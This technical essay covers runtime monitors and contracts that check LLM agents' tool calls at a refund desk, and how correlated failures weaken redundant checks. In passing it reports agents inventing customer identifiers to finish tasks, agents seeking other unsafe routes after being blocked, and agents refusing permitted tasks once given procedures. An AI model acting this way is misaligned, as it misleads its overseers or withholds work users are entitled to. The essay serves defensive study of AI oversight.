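The studies of judges mostly measure which of two answers a judge picks, so the shop can't take f from them. It has to collect wrong refunds from its own model and count how many the judge passes. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, an employee has to mark about 1,000 replies to find 100 errors. If the judge then passes 20 of these, the 95% confidence interval for f runs from about 13% to 29%, and the final error rate could be from 1.4% to 3.1%. After changing the model, the shop should measure f again, since the new model may make errors the judge misses more often.

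### Limits that apply to every filter

A better check can lower f, but a filter can use only the information it receives. Suppose two customers send identical emails and photographs of a chipped mug, but one of them chipped the mug after delivery. A filter that receives only the email, the photograph and the proposed refund has to treat the two cases alike, so it either accepts a wrong refund or rejects a right one.

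When a model's output is a program, Rice's theorem implies that any filter that never accepts a bad program will reject some good ones or fail to reach a verdict on them.

A filter that processes one reply at a time cannot check properties that depend on comparing several runs, such as whether customers who write in English and customers who write in Portuguese get the same refund for the same damage.

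## Checking the actions of language-model agents

An agent at the refund desk does more than write a reply. It looks up the order, asks for approval and sends the money, and each of these steps is a tool call. A request to pay might look like this:

```
{ "tool": "pay", "order": "A173", "amount": 50 }
```

When a language model requests a payment of 50 by calling `pay`, a program can compare 50 with a limit exactly, but it can't reliably judge the reasoning that led the model to that amount. Ordinary software has to pass the request to the bank before any money moves, and that software can refuse. `pay` can therefore have a precondition in Meyer's sense, which the surrounding code checks even though nobody can prove that the model will meet it.

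Access rights alone are too coarse for checking an agent's actions. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, give the example of an agent allowed to issue refunds up to a certain amount. That permission doesn't determine whether a particular refund needs a manager's approval. Checking this requires information about what happened earlier in the session.

How much a check can establish depends on the tool. `pay` takes an order and a number, so its arguments are easy to test. A tool that runs any command the model writes takes a program as its argument, and by Rice's theorem no check can decide for every program whether it will behave correctly. A shop can therefore make actions much easier to check by giving the agent narrow tools. Checks on tool calls also miss harm done through text alone, as when Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer.

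### ContrAgent

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, describe ContrAgent, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It records each action as one position in a trace and adds the tool's result when it arrives. It then evaluates a fixed vocabulary of predicates, which are yes-or-no tests that need no language model. For the refund desk they could include these:

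| Predicate | True if |
|---|---|
| Call(pay) | The agent calls `pay` |
| Num(pay, amount) ≤ 42 | The amount in the call is at most 42 |
| OutHas(approve, "granted") | The result of `approve` contains "granted" |
| Cnt(pay) ≤ 1 | The agent has called `pay` at most once |

A contract consists of an assumption and a guarantee, both written in linear temporal logic. The assumption may use only predicates determined by the agent's environment, such as those about tool results and permissions. As in the assume-guarantee contracts described earlier, a session meets the contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails.

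ContrAgent uses a version of the logic for finite traces, because every session ends. A rule such as "every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation" gets a negative verdict if the session ends with a refund still unconfirmed. Before the session ends, ContrAgent reminds the agent of what it still has to do.

Each formula corresponds to a finite automaton, like the three-state monitor for the approval rule. The automaton can't store dollar amounts, so the software keeps totals in ordinary counters, evaluates the predicates and passes on only the resulting true and false values. ContrAgent stores the part of the formula that the session still has to satisfy and simplifies it after each event, rather than building the whole automaton, so the work per call doesn't grow with the length of the session. This method never reports a false violation, but it may report a real one later than the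 full automaton would.

### A refund under contract

In the paper's refund example, the assumption is simply "true", and the guarantee requires an approval, forbids refunds before it and limits each refund to $42. With the predicates above, the shop could write a similar guarantee:

(¬Call(pay) W OutHas(approve, "granted")) ∧ G(Call(pay) ⇒ Num(pay, amount) ≤ 42)

One difference is deliberate. The paper's guarantee fails if a session ends with no approval at all, which would include every session in which the agent rightly refuses a refund. The operator W avoids this. A session might then go as follows:

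| Step | Proposed action | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the order | Allowed |
| 2 | `pay` $20 | Blocked, no approval yet |
| 3 | `approve`, which returns "granted" | Allowed |
| 4 | `pay` $50 | Blocked, over the limit |
| 5 | `pay` $20 | Allowed |

At step 4, Call(pay) is true and Num(pay, amount) ≤ 42 is false, so no continuation could satisfy the guarantee. ContrAgent rejects the call before any money moves and removes it from the trace. If the call stayed in the trace, the contract would remain violated and ContrAgent would have to reject step 5 too.

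The agent receives a message that identifies the contract, explains the problem and, where possible, suggests what to do next. The paper's example is "the action issue_refund was rejected: call check_policy first". A contract can also replace the call with a safer one or refer the case to a person.

If an assumption fails, the agent is no longer bound by its contract, so ContrAgent tries to prevent such failures. When a tool result would permanently violate an assumption, ContrAgent can withhold the result from the agent and report that the environment was at fault.

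The example contract still has gaps. The agent could pay $42 twice unless the shop adds Cnt(pay) ≤ 1. The listed predicates compare amounts only with constants, so a shop whose limit is the order total would have to fill in that total for each order. If the guarantee required only Call(approve), a request the manager turned down would count as an approval.

### A test with operating procedures

Xiao and his colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents have to follow written procedures in seven settings, such as a bank, a library and an online shop. Each setting had 40 tasks. The procedure permits some of the requests and forbids others. Success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completes, and safety is the share of forbidden ones that are correctly stopped. With an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the averages were:

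| Method | Success | Safety | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Judge model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The agent in the first row had never received the procedure, so its 32% is weak evidence of how willing it was to follow rules. Putting the procedure in the prompt made the agent too cautious, especially when there were many constraints. With ten or more, it completed only 18% of the permitted tasks. The judge model stopped nearly all the actions the procedure forbids, but also most of those it permits. This is an extreme case of the judge errors described in the previous section.

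ContrAgent's delay of 0.135 seconds is small compared with the time a task took without checks, about two seconds. Checking a call takes about a tenth of a millisecond, which suggests that most of the delay comes from the agent's extra steps after a block. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety fell to 45% when the procedure was in the prompt, while ContrAgent kept it at 98%. ContrAgent's success rate fell to 68%, because blocking bad actions doesn't help the agent find good ones.

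These results are strong, with some qualifications. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, a company whose open-source software was the starting point for ContrAgent's code, and they set up the competing methods themselves. SOPBench also supplies its procedures in a structured form, so writing the contracts took much less interpretation than it would from a shop's policy document.

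A further test suggests that 98% may be too high. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe sessions from 23 models, and the contracts detected about 75% of them. Correcting the most influential predicate by hand raised detection by only 0.3 percentage points. The monitor had read the events correctly, but the contracts didn't cover everything that had gone wrong. For 19 of the 23 models, the contracts raised false alarms in less than 1% of safe sessions.

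Other misses have a different cause. ContrAgent detected 87% of the unsafe sessions in R-Judge, a collection of 571 recorded agent sessions. The group calls the remaining cases "semantic rather than procedural" because the harm was in the meaning of a text, which no predicate on tool calls can test. At the refund desk, one such miss would be an approved $20 refund to a customer who had only asked about opening hours. Contracts can also stop many, but not all, of the harmful calls that outsiders trick an agent into making.

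### AgentSpec and Soteria

AgentSpec, a rule language by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, is earlier and simpler than ContrAgent. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. A rule for the shop might be "when the agent calls `pay`, if the amount exceeds the order total, block the call". The conditions concern the current situation, so for the approval rule somebody would have to program a condition that searches the session's history. In ContrAgent, the temporal formula expresses this check on the history.

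Both systems judge one call at a time, and a call can be permissible but lead to a dead end. Soteria, which He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, present, therefore has the agent write a plan before it uses any tool. The plan is a short program with branches, and the verifier Dafny tries to prove three things about it:

- every call meets its tool's precondition
- the plan can't get stuck before it reaches an end state
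- every path through it obeys the policy

The method is Hoare's, with each tool represented only by its contract. In one of the paper's examples, a plan cancels an airline booking without first checking whether any of its flights has already taken place. The proof fails, and the model gets an error message and tries again, up to eight times. Since the agent may later depart from the plan, a monitor also checks every call during the run. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan for another way to proceed.

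The group compared Soteria with other methods on 207 tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed without breaking a rule:

| Method | Airline | Retail | Files and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 52.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| AgentSpec | 56.0% | 37.7% | 9.3% |
| Soteria | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |

Soteria had no violations with any of the four models tested. But its monitor enforces the same formulas that the researchers used to count violations, so this result confirms that the software works but doesn't show whether the list of rules is complete. The checks also reduced the share of tasks completed. On tasks with files and documents, Opus completed 18.6% with Soteria and 30.2% without it, though more than half of those completed without it involved a violation.

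Proving the plan seems to contribute less than adding the monitor. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini reached 44% with an unproved plan and 46% with a proved one. Building plans from reusable parts raised this to 50%, and adding the monitor raised it to 60%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the same four figures were 32%, 32%, 38% and 62%.

### Safe success

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, are less optimistic about blocking. (Dantas and another of the authors also wrote *The 4/δ Bound*.) They systematically reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing what agents may do, and they recommend judging enforcement by the safe success rate:

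safe success rate = tasks completed correctly and without a violation / all tasks

A monitor that blocks every payment scores badly on this measure, and so does an agent that pays before asking for approval. According to the review, the most consequential finding is that a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The review attributes this to agents finding other unsafe routes after the checker blocked the first.

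The finding comes from Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*. They ran two small open models on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer. The checker was the same model as the agent, with a prompt containing safety rules. These are the shares of tasks completed, and of tasks completed safely:

| Model and domain | Completed, no checker | Safely, no checker | Completed, with checker | Safely, with checker |
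|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The safe success rate (SSR) was already close to zero without the checker, and adding the checker didn't lower it in any row. Blocking therefore can't have caused the low figures, although the review lists "Enforcement reduces SSR" among the field's principal claims. The study does show that agents with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

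Most of the violations were invented identifiers. In one run without the checker, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test system accepted the search, and the agent completed the task. The checker would probably have allowed it too, because it was instructed to approve every search for a customer's identity. The later audit, however, counted invented identifiers as violations.

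The 94% figure (93.7% before rounding) is the share of one model's retail sessions in which the audit found invented identifiers. It is hard to reconcile with the study's count of only 157 interventions in the 345 retail sessions with the checker. So in many sessions nothing stopped the invented identifier. The checker and the audit probably used different definitions of a violation.

### Why the results differ

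ContrAgent's 90% and 98% don't contradict a safe success rate below 5%, because the two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | ContrAgent on SOPBench | *The Verifier Tax* |
|---|---|---|
| Completed without checks | 91% of permitted tasks | 5% to 29% of all tasks |
| Checker | Exact predicates and temporal formulas | The agent's own model with a prompt |
| Rules | The benchmark's procedure, for checking and scoring | Stricter in the audit than in the checker |
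| After a block | A message, often with the required next step | A reason; after three rejections in a turn, the last proposal goes ahead |
| Measure | Success and safety on separate sets of tasks | Both in the same session |

The three-rejection rule mattered little because it took effect in only 28 sessions. The agents' weakness and the strict audit probably explain most of the low figures. Soteria's tests used a successor of τ-bench with the same two domains, and even unguarded agents completed between 20% and 52% of those tasks without a violation.

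A safe success rate means little without a list of the rules behind it, because a single rule can change the rate greatly. Xiao and colleagues also examined recorded sessions from that successor and counted a task as a success only if Claude 3.7 completed it in all four attempts without any violation. On the retail tasks the rate was 0%, because the model almost always wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same turn, which the policy forbids. Without that rule, the rate was 59%.

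Blocking a call can even help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a case in which small exact checks on tool arguments and database records raised both safety and task success. The blocked calls would have silently corrupted the data and left the agent unable to complete the task. An approval check at the refund desk might work similarly, since an agent can't easily take back money it has sent to the wrong customer.

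The review rates the evidence for the 94% and 5% figures "Very Low", the lowest of four grades in GRADE, a system from medicine, because it comes from one study with a narrow set of tasks and no reported margins of error. The grade means that further studies will probably produce substantially different figures. Seven of the review's nine principal claims received the same grade. The collection of studies is also incomplete, since a repeat of the search found ten eligible papers that the first search had missed.

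### Translating a policy into formulas

A shop's policy is usually written in plain language, and somebody has to translate it into formulas before a monitor can enforce it. Language models can write such formulas quickly, and most are well formed, but even a well-formed formula may not mean the same as the original policy.

The review's figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). In this benchmark, models translate descriptions of simple tasks, such as stacking blocks, into PDDL, a language for planning problems. A planning program can then search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. If the task is to build a tower of three blocks but the translated goal is a tower of two, the planner will solve the wrong problem. The benchmark therefore converts the translation and a correct version into graphs of objects and facts, fills in whatever the goals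 imply, and checks whether the graphs match.

Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% described a solvable problem, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. According to the review, the best model trained specifically for the task reached 34.2%. These models are old now, but newer results are still uneven. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini up to two chances to correct each translation. On *Planetarium* problems, 26.7% of the results had the right meaning, or 41.7% when the prompt included a worked example. On another benchmark, 84.2% did, but a program had generated its descriptions from the correct PDDL files, so they were probably easier to translate back.

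A second model is not much help in finding the errors. When Rosa and colleagues compared a model's verdicts on 24 translations with their own, 13 matched. Of the other 11, the model had accepted three unfaithful translations and rejected eight faithful ones.

All of this is indirect evidence about refund policies. A description of stacked blocks isn't a rule about the order of events, and the review grades this evidence "Very Low" as well. Still, it is easy to see how the same kind of error would affect a monitor. Suppose a model translates "no refund without approval" as follows:

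G(Call(pay) ⇒ F Call(approve))

The formula is well formed and relates payments to approvals, but it requires only that an approval comes at some point after each payment. ContrAgent would compile it correctly, and the monitor would enforce the wrong rule, letting the agent send the money and then reminding it to ask for approval before the session ends.

ContrAgent is designed to prevent such errors by limiting the model to the fixed vocabulary of predicates. It also translates each formula back into plain language for a person to review. An attentive reviewer should suspect a mistake in "Every payment is eventually followed by an approval", because approval normally comes before payment.

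Soteria's designers had a model draft the rules, then checked them against the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24 to 41 formulas. Even so, He and colleagues found wrongly encoded and missing rules later, while auditing their results. A shop can look for such errors before going live by running each formula on a few short traces whose verdicts it already knows. Here, a trace in which `pay` comes before `approve` would reveal the mistake, since the mistranslated formula accepts it.

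## Combining components whose failures are correlated

Under Hoare's composition rule, the guarantee for a whole program is as strong as the guarantees for its steps, however many steps there are. When each step is only probably correct, the probability that all of them are correct shrinks as steps are added. If the steps are independent and an agent gets each one right with probability 0.99, it gets all of 20 steps right with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), this probability drops below one half at 69 steps.

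### Bounds without independence

Suppose the shop knows only that each of the 20 steps fails in 1% of runs. If no two failures ever happen in the same run, they spoil 20 × 1% = 20% of runs. If they always happen in the same runs, they spoil only 1%. The probability that every step succeeds is therefore somewhere between 0.80 and 0.99. For m steps with success probabilities p₁ to pₘ, the general result is

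max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₘ)

These are the Fréchet bounds, and nobody can improve them without more information than the individual rates.

| | 20 steps at 0.99 | 4 steps at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.80 | 0 |
| Product, if independent | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Upper bound | 0.99 | 0.75 |

Assuming independence raises the guaranteed success rate of the 20 good steps by only two percentage points. The four mediocre steps have no guarantee without that assumption, because each fails in a quarter of runs, and if those failures never coincide, every run contains one.

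Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *A program logic for union bounds*, built the lower bound into a version of Hoare's rules. Each triple has a number β, and its postcondition fails with probability at most β. When two pieces of code run one after the other, their β values add up whether or not their failures are independent, so 20 steps with β = 0.01 each have a combined β of 0.2.

But a triple must hold from every starting state that satisfies the precondition, which is a strong requirement. If every triple meets it, the success probabilities can also be multiplied, because each step then succeeds with probability at least 0.99 whatever happened earlier. For average rates, such as those measured on a sample of emails, only adding the failure probabilities is valid.

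Bhardwaj's original rule for contracts between agents multiplies the agents' averages and a factor for each handoff, so five agents and four handoffs at 0.99 each give 0.91. It assumes that once a handoff is valid, the next agent's success doesn't depend on what happened inside the previous one.

### Chains and redundant pairs

Whether a wrong independence assumption is dangerous depends on how the components are arranged. In a chain, every component has to succeed. In a redundant pair, one component checks or backs up the other, and harm results only if both fail. Let c be the covariance of the two successes, which is positive if the components tend to fail on the same inputs. Then

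P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + c

P(both fail) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + c

The same c appears in both lines. For two components that each succeed 95% of the time, the extremes look like this:

| | Both succeed | Exactly one fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures never coincide | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Independent | 90.25% | 9.5% | 0.25% |
| Failures always coincide | 95% | 0% | 5% |

When component failures are positively correlated, multiplying the individual probabilities slightly overestimates how often the chain fails, but underestimates how often the redundant pair fails by a factor of up to 20.

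Components that never interact can still have correlated failures, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two models each get 1% of easy emails wrong and 41% of hard ones, and one email in ten is hard. Each model is wrong 5% of the time overall. Even if their errors on any given email are independent, both are wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², or about 1.7%. This is about seven times the 0.25% we would get by multiplying their overall error rates.

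### Long chains of agent steps

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on chains of up to 20 dependent tasks and also on each task alone. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the tasks alone, so if failures were independent, it should complete about 35% of the full 20-task chains. It completed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, because a chain is marked only on its last task and on the earlier results that later tasks need. A mistake that would fail a task run alone may therefore not count in the middle of a chain. Positively correlated failures would also raise the completion rate, but the benchmark can't show how much of the gap they explain.

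Errors can also cause further errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites figures for GPT-4 as a coding agent, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of that drop may occur because difficult edits are more likely to fail on the first attempt. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls the effect self-conditioning. From annotated runs, it estimates that something similar occurred in roughly 20% of failures on one agent benchmark, 33% on another and 48% on a third. Self-conditioning makes recovery harder but does not affect the chance of a flawless run, because such a run contains no earlier error.

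Positively correlated errors make long chains fail less often than the product of the steps' success rates predicts, not more often, as *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues. If 20 steps each fail 1% of the time and always fail together, 99% of runs have no errors, while the paper's formula gives at most 12%. The paper is right that correlation increases the variance of the number of errors per run, but this is because the errors are concentrated in a few runs, which leaves more runs with none.

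### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The classic test of redundancy used N-version programming, in which several teams of programmers write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail independently once in 1,000 runs, at least two will fail on the same run only about three times in a million.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, 9 at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27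 programs on a million more random cases and compared the 241 results per case with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 126 such cases.

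About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to detect when three points lie on a straight line. The angle at any one of the points is then either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Students at both universities made the same kinds of mistake, so the shared errors didn't come from a single lecture course.

The result annoyed supporters of the method, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent it. He and his former students objected that the programmers were students working without a prescribed development method, that the program was small and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also cited a UCLA study of six programs in six languages, which had found hardly any identical faults.

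In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had counted faults but never tested whether programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults look unrelated. The UCLA specification also ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for diversity than their own six-page specification. A NASA-led group, with 20 programs and a development method close to UCLA's, had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

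The critics had no data that contradicted this result on independence. They were right that one small program can't show how much a stricter process would help, but Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to this application from the start and had not claimed that redundancy was useless. According to the reply, an average group of three versions failed on about 40 cases in a million, compared with 700 for a single version. That is a large improvement, though independent failures would have reduced the number to about one.

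For aircraft, experiments may be unable to settle the dispute. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that tests can't justify the independence assumption at the level of reliability aircraft need, because joint failures would be too rare to observe enough of them in a practical amount of time.

### The same experiment with coding agents

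In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents. Using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, they produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

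Changing the language or the agent didn't remove the overlap. In 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, both programs had failures, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same cases. Most faults concerned two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

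Ron and colleagues also took majority votes in every possible group of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. Much of the improvement in the average came from outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times. No group failed more than 419 times, but voting helped little in groups where two members shared the circle fault. All 11 accepted programs from one agent system, OpenAI's Codex, never failed, so any one of them alone would have done at least as well as any group, but this was known only after the million tests.

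### Two copies of one language model

The finished programs in these experiments were ordinary software, but at the refund desk the components that check one another may themselves be language models. In August 2026 Bhardwaj and colleagues reported a test of the independence assumption on 18,000 tasks. They had registered their predictions, sample sizes and main analysis before collecting the results.

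In each task, one agent did some work and handed it to another. The tasks came from shops and banks and included applying a refund policy. Ordinary code, with no judge model involved, decided whether each agent had met its contract. The first agent always ran on Mistral's mistral-small-24b. The second ran on the same model, on a smaller one from Mistral, or on Google's gemma-3-12b, for 6,000 tasks each:

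| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail, as a share of tasks where either fails | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39% | 37% | 36% | 90% | 784 |
| Other model, same vendor | 39% | 51% | 38% | 74% | 131 |
| Other model, other vendor | 38% | 37% | 33% | 79% | 107 |

The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. If the agents fail independently, the ratio is 1.

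Two copies of the same model failed together on 2,177 of the 2,418 tasks on which either failed. Using a different model clearly weakened the association between failures, but changing the vendor as well had no consistent further effect. The 74% in the middle row looks better than the 79% below it only because the smaller Mistral model often failed alone. The odds ratio doesn't depend on such differences in the same way, and by that measure the gap between the two vendors is within sampling error. The group had predicted a further drop but reported finding none.

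Some of these joint failures may have occurred because the second agent received bad work from the first, so the group also ran arrangements in which the agents never saw each other's output. These arrangements give a better figure for judging redundancy. Two copies of mistral-small-24b still failed together on 83% to 85% of the tasks on which either failed.

The main experiment was a chain, in which both agents must succeed, so the correlation helped. Both copies succeeded on 60% of tasks, while multiplying their success rates gives 38%. The paper warns that multiplication overstates a system's reliability, but this applies only when one agent is there to catch the other's mistakes.

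Other studies also give little reason to rely on a change of vendor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice would give a third. Coming from the same company raised agreement by about two percentage points on this dataset and seven on a larger one, so the vendor seems to matter a little. More accurate models agreed more, even across companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people.

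### When each agent fails 5% of the time

Suppose the shop runs two agents on every refund, each wrong 5% of the time, and a bad refund goes out only if both are wrong. If J is the share of failures that coincide, as in the 90% above, both fail with probability 2 × 0.05 × J / (1 + J):

| Assumption | Both fail |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.25% |
| Different model and vendor, odds ratio 107 | 3.3% |
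| Same model, odds ratio 784 | 4.3% |
| Same model, J = 90% | 4.7% |

With the last figure, the second agent prevents only about one bad refund in 19, so its false acceptance rate is 95%.

The last three rows extrapolate from agents that failed more than a third of the time to agents that fail one time in 20, and nobody has shown that this works. When the group put the stronger model Grok 4.5 first in the chain, it failed on 1.7% of tasks and the second agent failed on 5.9%. J was only 29%, but both agents failed on 33 of the same tasks, when we would expect about two if their failures were independent, so their failures were still correlated.

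The main figure comes from a single mid-sized model, and the group makes no claim about the best current models. Both replacement models differed from the original in ability as well as in training, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two. The researchers also wrote the contracts and the scoring code themselves. However, the lead author designed the framework being tested, and the result contradicts one of his own assumptions, which makes the result somewhat more believable.

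### A floor from joint measurements

If the shop can't assume independence and the Fréchet bound is too weak, it can measure how often groups of agents succeed together. Suppose three agents each succeed 60% of the time and every pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. These figures still don't determine how often all three succeed. Both columns below fit them exactly:

| Agents that succeed | Lowest case | Highest case |
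|---|---|---|
| All three | 33.0% | 46.5% |
| Exactly two | 40.4% | 0% |
| Exactly one | 0% | 40.4% |
| None | 26.5% | 13.0% |

Bhardwaj and colleagues find such extremes with a linear program, a standard method for minimising a quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities of the possible outcomes, of which there are eight for three agents. These probabilities can't be negative, must add up to 1, and must match the measurements. The program finds the smallest possible probability that all agents succeed. Since the measurements come from samples, the researchers put a confidence interval around each one and allow any value inside it. The resulting lower bound holds with 95% confidence however the failures are related, provided the tasks are independent.

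The table's lowest case sets a floor for the chain but not for a majority vote. In that case, at least two agents succeed 73% of the time, which is the best possible result for a vote, compared with only 46.5% in the highest case. A team that uses voting would have to run the program again with the majority as its target.

A more common approach is to fit a model of the dependence. One standard model attributes all the correlation to a single shared influence with a normal distribution. For the three agents above it gives 39.2%, and if the lowest case is the true one, that is six points too high. The group simulated this situation 200 times for each of several sample sizes and computed a 95% lower bound from the fitted model:

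| Tasks in the sample | Bound is below the true value |
|---|---|
| 250 | 36% of the time |
| 500 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 3% |
| 2,000 | 1% |

The bound should have been below the true value 95% of the time. More data made it worse because the margin of error shrank around the wrong number, 39.2%. Data on single agents and pairs can't reveal the mistake, since they look the same in both cases. When the model's assumption was true, its bound worked as intended. The linear program's floor was below the true value in every simulation.

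On real data from four agents running the same model, measurements of single agents and pairs gave a lower bound of 0.2455 on the probability that all four succeed. Adding the rates at which each group of three succeeded together raised the bound to 0.4116. All four actually succeeded on 53% of the 717 tasks. With that many complete runs, the shop could skip the linear program and compute an ordinary lower confidence bound, which would be about 0.50. The linear program is useful when the shop has run the agents in twos and threes but never all together.

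The number of unknowns doubles with each agent. Four agents have 16 possible outcomes, 20 have about a million, and the group considers a chain of 50 infeasible. The floor also applies only to the mix of tasks, the arrangement and the model versions measured, so the shop would have to repeat all the measurements after each model upgrade.
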